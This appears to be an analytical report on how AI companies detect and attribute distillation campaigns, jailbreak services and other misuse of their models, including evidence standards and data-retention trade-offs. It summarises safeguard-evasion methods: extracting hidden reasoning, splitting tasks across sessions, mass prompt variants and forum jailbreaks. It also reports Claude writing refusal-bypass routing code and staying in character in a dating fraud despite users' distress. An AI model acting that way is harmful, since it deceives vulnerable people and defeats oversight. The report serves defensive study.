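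If the link is sound, the logs alone are enough to show that an adversary had found the weakness and was using it. They may also give the developer some warning, because thousands of failed attempts are hard to miss. Staff can check which attempts succeeded and block those techniques before the larger campaign begins. But a more careful attacker could spread the trial over several months or run most of it on another company's model.

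When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. This is weak evidence of distillation, because many honest customers try a new model on the first day, and companies whose business is comparing models have to. It is better evidence that one party controlled the accounts. If one in ten ordinary accounts switches on the day of a release, several hundred accounts under different names that all switch within the same hour are probably following the same instructions.

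Anthropic detected this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so staff could follow the campaign from data collection to launch. However, the operators keep collecting answers during such monitoring unless the developer blocks them or makes the answers less useful.

Operators also respond to defences. In September 2026 the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) issued a joint advisory on distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies documented attempts to switch automatically to another access route after a block, and to check whether a provider had changed its model's behaviour to hinder extraction. These checks may also show up in the provider's logs, since an easy way to run one is to keep asking questions whose answers the operators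 already know.

Zhipu first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards in that area. It gave up, and its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they switched because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A drop in extraction attempts against one model may therefore mean only that the operators have moved to another.

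### Requests from rivals' own customers

According to Anthropic, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Over one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

If Moonshot divided the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, fewer than many individual users send. The requests also read naturally, because real people wrote them for their own purposes. A detector that looks for high volumes or repeated templates would probably miss this traffic, just as Khilar's best detector usually missed campaigns built from real users' messages.

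The contents of the requests were more revealing, because they didn't fit accounts that seemed to belong to unrelated people in Singapore or Japan. One user, whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company included working passwords and internal code. DeepSeek also relayed customers' requests, including some from a technician handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. A request addressed to Kimi would be even more surprising from such an account.

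Anthropic describes what the relayed requests contained but not how its staff first noticed them. Staff may have spotted such mismatches, or found material from earlier conversations in new requests. Anthropic gives users a coded reference to Claude's hidden reasoning, so that a conversation can continue without revealing the reasoning. Moonshot saved these references and put them into new conversations, where it got Claude to turn them back into text. A developer could search its logs for references that appear in conversations they did not come from. It could also search new requests for its model's past answers, since Zhipu sent captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up.

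Relaying alone does not show distillation, because a company short of computing power might relay requests just to keep its service running. Anthropic's case against Moonshot and DeepSeek therefore depends on its further finding that they extracted reasoning traces for training.

Xiaomi, a phone maker that also develops the MiMo models, instead saved its customers' conversations and replayed them through Claude to generate training data. It apparently did not show customers Claude's answers. Most of this traffic began as an extended free trial of a MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect the conversations. The timing is only weak evidence of that motive, because companies also offer free trials to attract customers.

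### Google's and OpenAI's accounts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. One instruction required the reasoning to be in the same language as the user's question. An ordinary Korean or Brazilian user might want that too, but the prompts covered so many kinds of tasks that Google suspected an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

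Google's systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. The company did not say who was responsible, but it attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, whereas Anthropic's reports deal with Chinese labs. Google says some of its real-time defences can make answers less useful for training a student model, which may be why distillers check whether a model's behaviour has changed.

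OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, and at first it mainly suspected DeepSeek. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* traces the public accusations to January 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke about the matter. OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. This is evidence of what identifiable people did, which traffic patterns alone cannot provide. The US agencies date DeepSeek's activity to at least late 2024.

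Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw low-level activity from one campaign on 1 July 2026. The activity grew gradually until 24 and 25 July, when 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same extraction pattern. That is an average of four prompts per user, so a limit on the volume from any one account would have caught almost nothing. Alibaba's accounts, by contrast, averaged about 850 exchanges a day at the peak of its campaign. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation it had been tracking, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

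The operators moved protected reasoning from one conversation to another and had the model write it out, much as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did with Claude. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic both connected a similar technique with the same rival, which gives each account some support. But the technique is poor evidence of who was using it, because different groups can find it independently. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and OpenAI says the weakness also exists in other companies' models. The technique's use by both Moonshot and DeepSeek therefore does not show that one learned it from the other.

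### From a pattern to a company's name

To detect a campaign, a developer has to show that many accounts are working together to collect a model's answers. Attributing the campaign also requires showing who is directing those accounts. There is much less published evidence for attribution than for detection.

| Campaign | Evidence of a coordinated pattern | Published grounds for naming a company |
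|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | Synchronised traffic, shared payments, bulk requests for reasoning | Request metadata that Anthropic traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot, February | Hundreds of accounts of several types, aimed at the same skills | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax, February | Heavy traffic on coding and tool use, rapid switch to a new model | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched public product plans |
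| Alibaba, September | One fixed instruction added to each request, move to new accounts after a ban | "High confidence", without specific grounds |
| Gemini campaign | Over 100,000 prompts, with an instruction about the language of the reasoning | Google named no company |
| OpenAI, July | Thousands of users with the same extraction pattern | OpenAI named Moonshot without technical evidence |

Request metadata is information that accompanies a request's text, such as details of the software that sent the request. Metadata that identifies a particular researcher is strong evidence that the researcher, or somebody using their equipment, was involved. It is weaker evidence that the researcher's company ordered the work, although millions of exchanges would be expensive for someone acting privately. Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same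 actors on their own services.

The match with MiniMax's product plans is weaker evidence. Several Chinese labs release new models every few months, so a large campaign will often end shortly before one of their launches. The match is useful mainly as support when investigators have already identified a lab by other means.

Proxy services make attribution harder. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing the whole pool to Alibaba would wrongly include some of its rivals' requests. The companies also used resellers that automatically jumble users' metadata, according to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*.

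In September, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had built it to harvest conversations for training. An ordinary reseller might also leave out Chinese models, since customers in China do not need a proxy service to use them, so the hidden ownership is more suspicious than the choice of models.

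### The dispute over the evidence

The main replies have come from the Chinese government. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the American allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. In July, after the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, China insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026).

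The accused companies appear to have said little in public. Alibaba had not responded when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a story on the June letter. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian called the accusation in the letter an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

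The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic and Google both call it a legitimate method. They object that rivals used their models without permission and, according to Anthropic, through fake accounts. The ministry's argument is relevant to whether that should count as wrongdoing, but it is not another explanation for the traffic.

Sceptics' stronger objection is that outsiders cannot examine the evidence. Anthropic has published totals and descriptions but not the logs, and OpenAI told Johnson that it would share nothing more "for security reasons". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence when the US government accused Moonshot over the model. Developers do have reasons for secrecy, since the logs contain other people's private conversations and publishing the exact signs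 would help distillers avoid them. But those reasons would apply even if the attribution were wrong, so secrecy is not evidence for either side. An independent auditor could examine the logs without publishing them.

Agreement between several accusers makes their claims somewhat more credible. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe attempts to extract hidden reasoning, and the US agencies describe similar behaviour. But the companies share indicators (traces, such as network addresses, that link activity to an operation), and Anthropic also passes them to the authorities. If one company misattributes activity and the others rely on its attribution, all four reports may rest on the same error. The agencies may have intelligence of their own, but outsiders can't tell how much of the advisory depends on it.

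Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute, because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In its February statement, it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for those restrictions because large-scale distillation requires such chips. These interests are a good reason to distrust its broader conclusions, especially its claim that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but a weaker reason to think it invented the traffic. Some of what it disclosed is unflattering, including that rivals repeatedly got around its bans and recovered reasoning it had tried to hide. It also made specific claims, such as those about the relaying of customers' requests, that Moonshot and DeepSeek could try to refute from their own records.

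Honest evaluation can also look like extraction, as the false alarms in Khilar's tests showed. A company that asks a model 10,000 test questions ten times each will produce 100,000 exchanges, about as many as Google found and two-thirds of the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. False names and foreign network addresses are weak evidence of extraction among users in China, because Anthropic bans Chinese customers and anyone there who wants to evaluate Claude may need them too.

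This objection is much weaker for the largest campaigns. Alibaba's total is about 1,500 times the size of that evaluation, and its operators added an instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. An evaluator mostly needs the final answers and might check the reasoning for a sample of them. The objection is stronger for DeepSeek's February total by volume alone, but DeepSeek's bulk requests for reasoning still need an explanation.

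The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a rival gained. A lab may discard most of the answers, or use them to teach its model something it would soon have learned anyway. Some researchers have credited Kimi K3's performance to technical innovations. The September report lists the Qwen versions that it says benefited from Claude's answers, but doesn't name any Kimi version.

Anthropic replies that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a related OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks, in which student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on summaries. Both results make it plausible that the stolen traces were valuable.

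The Chinese labs already had capable models, so they may have gained less from copying than a lab with a weaker model would. CyberScoop reported that the US agencies nevertheless described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Traffic logs are not enough to establish this. Testing it would require comparing a rival's model with the same model trained without the copied answers, which only the rival could do.

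## How investigators follow one flagged request to a wider operation

An extraction campaign can involve millions of requests, but an investigation into other misuse may start with one blocked request or one email from an outsider. Staff then have to work out who the user is, what they are trying to do, and whether they are acting alone. This work is called threat intelligence, which means finding, investigating, attributing and disrupting hostile activity, and sharing the results.

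### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps its investigators follow: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources. For example, the research project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who was producing propaganda for a local radio station. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a Russian operation aimed at African readers after a lead from Meta.

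An outside tip can be more useful than a detector's flag because it starts investigators with an account that is more likely to belong to an attacker. A careful outsider has a reason for naming a particular account, whereas a detector searches all of them.

Investigators then search for other accounts that share an indicator with the first. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the indicator was an email address that someone had used to register a ChatGPT account and, according to outside security researchers, to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software. An email address is a strong link because strangers rarely share one, whereas hundreds may share a network address. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to one Claude account partly because the sites all ran on the same hosting setup. On one day, they had also published nearly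 identical articles within three minutes of each other.

A link between accounts doesn't show that they are all doing the same thing. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were writing software for attack drones, but the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Investigators also can't assume that each account has only one user. Another account that Anthropic investigated was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

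Investigators also have to consider innocent explanations. OpenAI banned a small group of accounts that drafted emails offering paid consulting work to US officials and policy analysts, though it acknowledges that some of these requests resembled ordinary recruitment. The accounts looked suspicious partly because the supposed employer was in Hong Kong, but the users wrote in the simplified Chinese characters typical of the mainland and were mostly active during mainland business hours. A real Hong Kong firm could employ people on the mainland, so these signs are modest evidence. The emails also followed a known pattern for recruiting spies, with vague work, generous pay and a quick move to a video call. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails.

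### How sure the companies are

An investigator may know which country an operation comes from without knowing which organisation runs it, or know the organisation but not its client. Anthropic traced the 70 news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm who had paid for the articles. In Bangladesh, it found one person using 29 accounts to produce fake news that favoured the Awami League, a political party, but no proof that the party was involved. Propaganda that favours a party is only weak evidence that the party ordered it, because supporters may produce it on their own.

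Operators sometimes supply better evidence themselves. Users in Iran hid their location with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which disguise where traffic comes from, but told Claude where they worked and what they did there. Anthropic checked these statements against public sources and the official branding on the users' documents. Users have little reason to invent an employer when asking for help with their work, though some do lie to get past a model's safeguards.

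The companies express their certainty in words. Anthropic often writes that it "assesses" something, sometimes with "high confidence", and OpenAI prefers "likely" and "very likely". In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, OpenAI writes that the operators of one group of accounts "likely" worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. It could not establish which institution the operators of a second group belonged to. It also noticed that an account on X had posted images used in an earlier Chinese operation, but anyone can repost an image, and OpenAI judged this insufficient to connect the two conclusively.

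None of these judgements comes with a percentage. Under a written standard, US intelligence agencies use "likely" to mean a 55% to 80% chance, and they rate their confidence separately, based on how good the evidence is. Readers can't assume that AI companies use these words the same way.

After attributing an operation as far as they can, staff ban the accounts and train detectors to recognise the group's habits in case it returns. They also share indicators with other companies and governments, but these can go out of date quickly. One Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they no longer did. A description of the old version would then be of little use.

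All the companies withhold important details. Anthropic often says only that it found an operation through "internal investigations", so readers can't tell how many innocent accounts its staff examined. OpenAI publishes screenshots of public posts, which outsiders can check, but not the account records behind its attributions. Google disclosed the number of prompts in the Gemini extraction campaign without naming a suspect. Microsoft has taken some of its evidence to court, where defendants can contest it.

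### A blocked grant application

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The research could have helped scientists develop vaccines, but it could also have made the virus more dangerous. Although the classifier had already blocked every related exchange, staff investigated further because the application presented the work as civilian but placed it at a military research institute.

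Anthropic found that such a request would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Many were virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, with ties to both civilian and military institutions. The platform sent their traffic through computers in the United States and used a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic could not have reviewed the content later. The investigation may therefore have depended on one request taking an unusual route.

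The platform's developers were less careful with their own work. For help building the platform, they used Claude through resellers and fake accounts that did not have zero data retention. In their conversations with Claude, they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to its refusals. They had also built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

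Anthropic concluded that researchers associated with the work wanted American models and that the platform treated these researchers as important customers. The developers' own words and code are strong evidence for this. Anthropic also concluded that highly concerning research was already under way. The published evidence for that was weaker in May, because a grant application describes work that applicants hope to do. Anthropic later saw the platform's users using Claude to help edit research outputs, and inferred that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

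Neither conclusion shows that anyone was planning a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It also withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check the military connection that prompted the investigation. That connection would be weak evidence by itself. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

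Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's users were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

The developers also rerouted the platform's biology requests to more permissive models. Before release, they tested this version with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals. A blocked request had exposed the platform, and they designed the new routing to keep any more from appearing in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic could have mistaken the resulting fall in blocked requests for success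 if it had not also seen the developers' work.

### Harm that no single conversation reveals

In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles were characters played by Claude. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Each person received fewer than seven messages a day on average, which is unremarkable for someone who thinks they have met a possible partner.

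The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic says that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. In a few of the sampled conversations, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A classifier that judged each message separately would have had little reason to flag any of them, since playing a romantic character is harmless if the customer knows it is a machine.

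The evidence of fraud came from outside the individual conversations. Users had to buy coins to keep sending messages. The studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, and it had a display that appeared only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app. An honest companion service might also charge for messages, but it would have no reason to hide its real display from reviewers.

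The studio also divided the work between AI providers. It used another company's model to suggest replies for the real people it had hired to make video calls and convince doubters, and an image model to make profile pictures. Each provider could see only its own part, and a request to edit a portrait is even less suspicious than a flirtatious message. Anthropic therefore shared its findings with the other AI companies. It published some of the network's web addresses but told only Apple and Google how the apps evaded review, because publishing the method would have taught it to other fraudsters.

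### Attackers who use a customer's key

A business usually connects its software to a model with an access key, a long password that identifies the customer. Criminals associated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole several keys while breaking into companies. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. Anthropic says the criminals took the keys from its customers' systems, not its own.

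An attacker who steals an API key can use the model for free, and the requests appear to come from the key's owner. They are hardest to notice when the owner is a large customer. An attacker who sends 2,000 requests a day would triple the traffic of a business that normally sends 1,000, but would add only 1% to that of a business that sends 200,000. A French-speaking activist hid even better by rotating between several stolen keys, which were the only keys used in a month-long campaign against political parties and media organisations.

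The content of the requests may be a better clue than their number. If an online shop normally uses its key to answer questions about deliveries, and the key is then used to write tools for breaking into networks, the shop has probably lost control of it, although it might have hired someone to test its security. The developer can find out by asking the customer. It can also look for one attack that continues under different keys. In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal stole an AI vendor's keys and switched to them while still attacking that vendor. If two unconnected customers seem to be attacking the same company, one person may be using both keys.

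In December 2024, Microsoft sued the unidentified members of a network it calls Storm-2139 over a similar theft. In February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the network used customer credentials that had leaked online to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, bypassed the safeguards, and resold the access. Buyers used it to make harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network relied on. Members then speculated about each other's identities, and some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. The seizure therefore disrupted the business and produced new evidence, though people trying to shift blame are not reliable witnesses.

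### Evidence from other platforms

A developer can often see that someone is planning an operation but not whether they carried it out. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report that clearly described the same campaign.

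The refused request showed intent, and the progress report suggested that somebody had gone ahead without ChatGPT. But people often exaggerate in progress reports to their superiors, so OpenAI looked for independent evidence of the campaign. The report listed hashtags that the campaign had supposedly launched, including an odd Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found the phrase on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, in posts from late October onwards. It accompanied cartoons that attacked Takaichi on themes in the original plan, and many of the accounts were new.

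This match is strong evidence because hardly anyone else would have used such a strange phrase. A common hashtag with Takaichi's name would have been almost no evidence. The user might have seen the posts and falsely taken credit for them, but that would not explain why the plan came first.

Public traces also showed that the campaign achieved little. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108. This evidence was probably incomplete, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI could not verify many of the user's other claims, including some about offline events. It describes the user as associated with Chinese law enforcement but does not say how it established this.

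### What investigators cannot see without stored requests

These investigations depended on comparing requests made at different times. Zero data retention prevents such comparisons, although automated checks can still examine each request as it arrives. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks what security tools can detect. Either question might come from a defender, but the combination is more suspicious.

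Attackers can also get around safeguards by deliberately splitting up a task. Claude refused nine of an Iranian user's ten direct requests for malicious software, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller pieces over several sessions.

Attackers can also exploit a system without memory by sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will work (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The successful request probably won't be flagged, but if the developer stores requests, staff can see the failed attempts around it.

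Stored requests are less useful when they come through a proxy service, because staff can't easily tell which ones came from the same person. If attackers use several companies' models in turn, no single company has the full record, even if all of them store everything.

### The 30-day rule and its costs

Anthropic tried to reduce the first of these blind spots when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, business customers with zero data retention could use the model only if they let Anthropic or its cloud partners keep their requests and answers for 30 days. Staff could not read these records by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they could not alter recorded each access.

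Customers still had reasons to object. Banks, hospitals and law firms have legal duties about who may see their clients' information, and each additional company that stores it could leak it. A day after the launch, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explains that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, and that Microsoft feared exposing confidential information to a rival. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules.

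OpenAI normally keeps business customers' requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers can opt out. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system for these customers, announced on 19 August, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests. The requests stay on the customer's own computers or in encrypted form on OpenAI's, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

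About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar plan. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the move to pushback from businesses. The plan, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, lets customers store the records themselves and have their own staff review the alerts. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention. In November, 30-day retention was still the default, and the temporary exception also applied to the new Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

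| Arrangement | Where the requests stay | Who can read a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero data retention | The developer keeps nothing | Only the customer, if it has its own records |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's planned system | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff, if it chooses |
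| OpenAI's system | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | The customer's staff |

There is little public evidence of how much the 30-day rule helped. Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved older models, which the rule did not cover. Criminals may have avoided Fable because of its safeguards, or Anthropic may have missed some of their activity. The rule would not have exposed the chikungunya platform's users if they used only older models with zero data retention.

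Records kept for 30 days would cover the three weeks of attacks with the stolen ShinyHunters key. But if staff had first noticed the theft 45 days after it began, they would have lost the first 15 days of records, except for any requests that software had already flagged.

Alerting the customer should work well when someone has stolen its key, because the customer wants to stop the theft and can quickly tell which requests are its own. It works badly when the customer is a reseller that profits from the misuse, since the alert warns the suspect. For severe risks only, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer and have staff read flagged requests, but it must first notify that customer in writing, which could also warn a suspect.

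## Evidence from criminal forums and resold AI services

Criminals may discuss or advertise what they are doing even when a developer has no record of a customer's requests. Security companies employ analysts to read the forums and Telegram channels where criminals trade tools, stolen data and advice. They can find techniques and services that nobody had detected from logs. But people who post there usually want customers or a reputation, so they have reasons to exaggerate.

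### From boasts to working tools

On 8 June 2026, a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major language model, according to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026). Someone without a jailbreak could just as easily say this, so the claim is very weak evidence. Two days later, a user of the forum ReHub claimed to have bypassed the restrictions on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the day before, and posted a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file. This post is much more useful to Anthropic because its staff can test the file. If it works, the model has a weakness and everyone who downloaded the file has the technique.

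A tutorial is more credible when other users confirm that it worked for them, although those users may be the author's friends or the author under other names. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two sellers of AI access who were new to the forums but quickly received endorsements.

Paying customers show that a product is in demand, but not that it works. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to the sellers of a criminal chatbot called WormGPT in the summer of 2023. The researchers also paid for access to WormGPT and two other services, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, and received nothing from any of them.

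The strongest evidence is a working tool whose underlying model researchers have identified, because that model's developer then knows its own model is involved. But the tool's customers don't learn the jailbreak. A thousand of them may depend on one operator's technique, so a technique can be widely used even if no other attackers have learned it.

| Evidence | The model has a weakness | An adversary has the technique | Someone is using it | It is spreading |
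|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | None |
| Tutorial that others confirm | Strong if the developer can repeat it | Strong if it works | Moderate | Strong if the others are different people |
| Product with customers | Weak until someone tests it | Weak until someone tests it | Moderate if it works | Weak |
| Working tool with an identified model | Strong if the model normally refuses such requests | Strong, for the operator | Strong if the customers are real | Weak |

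### Trim's tutorial and product

In March 2026, a new user called Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum on six named techniques for bypassing Claude Opus's safeguards. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), a report from the security company Cato Networks, dates the post to 13 March. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), a news story on the research, gives 31 March, which fits better with Maor's remark that the product came "nearly three months later". Trim said the tutorial was meant to earn the forum's trust. Another user replied in technical detail, confirming that the methods worked.

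On 21 June, Trim returned to advertise AI Pentest Checker, a platform that automatically searches websites for security weaknesses. According to the advertisement, Claude Opus 4.8 examined the most serious findings and GLM-5, a model from Zhipu, wrote reports on how to exploit them. The platform also used 14 conventional scanning tools. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help make money from it. Maor and Mascellino both call the platform commercial, but neither reports a sale.

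The tutorial is better evidence than the product because Anthropic can try the techniques. The only evidence that the product runs on a jailbroken Claude model is Trim's own claim, and a seller has an obvious reason to name a famous model. Anthropic could check the claim using a public gallery of scans that Trim linked to. If Claude helped with those scans, Anthropic's logs should contain requests about the same websites at about the same times. The requests may appear under other people's names, since Trim's tutorial also directed readers to a reseller of cheap Claude access keys.

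### How researchers traced Kriminal to Grok

Kriminal.ai is a chatbot for criminals that anyone can find through Google, with subscriptions from $12.99 a month. In August 2026, researchers at the security company ThreatDown concluded that it was a jailbreak wrapped around another company's model, which its operators deny.

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* explains that the researchers first read the code that the website sends to every visitor's browser. The code listed Kriminal's suppliers, with links to the billing pages where the operators top up their credit. The entry for xAI, the company behind the Grok models, described Grok as the main engine for all chats.

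The researchers then asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name its underlying model, and it answered that it was Grok 4. It also revealed hidden instructions to ignore its restrictions and named the same web search supplier that appears in the code. ThreatDown treats these answers as only suggestive, because operators can make a chatbot give any answer they like. The chatbot's answer about its model also matches the code only on the company, because the code lists versions of Grok 3. That list could be out of date, which would explain the difference.

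The code is the stronger evidence because the operators had little reason to invent a list of suppliers that contradicts their own advertising. The code also lists Claude, for work on long documents, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that the chatbot's answers did not confirm this. The code does not show how Kriminal got access to Claude.

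Kriminal claimed on its website to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified these figures, and even if true, they amount to only about eight messages per user. Since Kriminal adds the same hidden instructions to every request, xAI could search its logs for that text, find the operators' accounts and count the real traffic. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported on 19 August that xAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against the operators.

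### Criminal AI without a jailbreak

Later that month, analysts at Sophos found an AI service called Luciferus advertised on the forum Exploit as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claims that it runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Markovic (2026) reported in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that Sophos could not verify this and believed, with low confidence, that Luciferus was based on Alibaba's Qwen. The forum post listed subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month, but the service's website listed them at $22 to about $47.

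The analysts asked Luciferus for a simple program that would let an attacker control someone else's computer. The cheapest version of the service supplied source code, which the analysts did not run. The response is fairly good evidence that Luciferus answers criminal requests, but not that ChatGPT or Claude has a weakness. If the seller runs an altered copy of Qwen on private computers, no AI company receives the requests or can block them.

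The sales pitch may be slight evidence that the safeguards on commercial models work, because criminals would have less reason to pay for an alternative if jailbreaks were cheap and reliable.

### Counting prompts, services and posts

Security companies choose which cases to publish, so their examples can't show how common such services are. Researchers have tried to find out by collecting posts and listings in bulk.

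The first large study of jailbreaks shared online, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covered 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks, shared by 803 accounts. About 79% of these accounts shared only one jailbreak, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. Five of the jailbreaks succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, so a technique can stay useful long after it becomes public. Most of the sources were open to anyone, so the counts are weak evidence of what criminals do.

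Lin and colleagues studied criminal markets in roughly the same period. Of 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, only 25 advertised criminal AI services, and these led the researchers to 14 services. They also found 198 free chatbots on two public platforms that would produce malicious material, for a total of 212.

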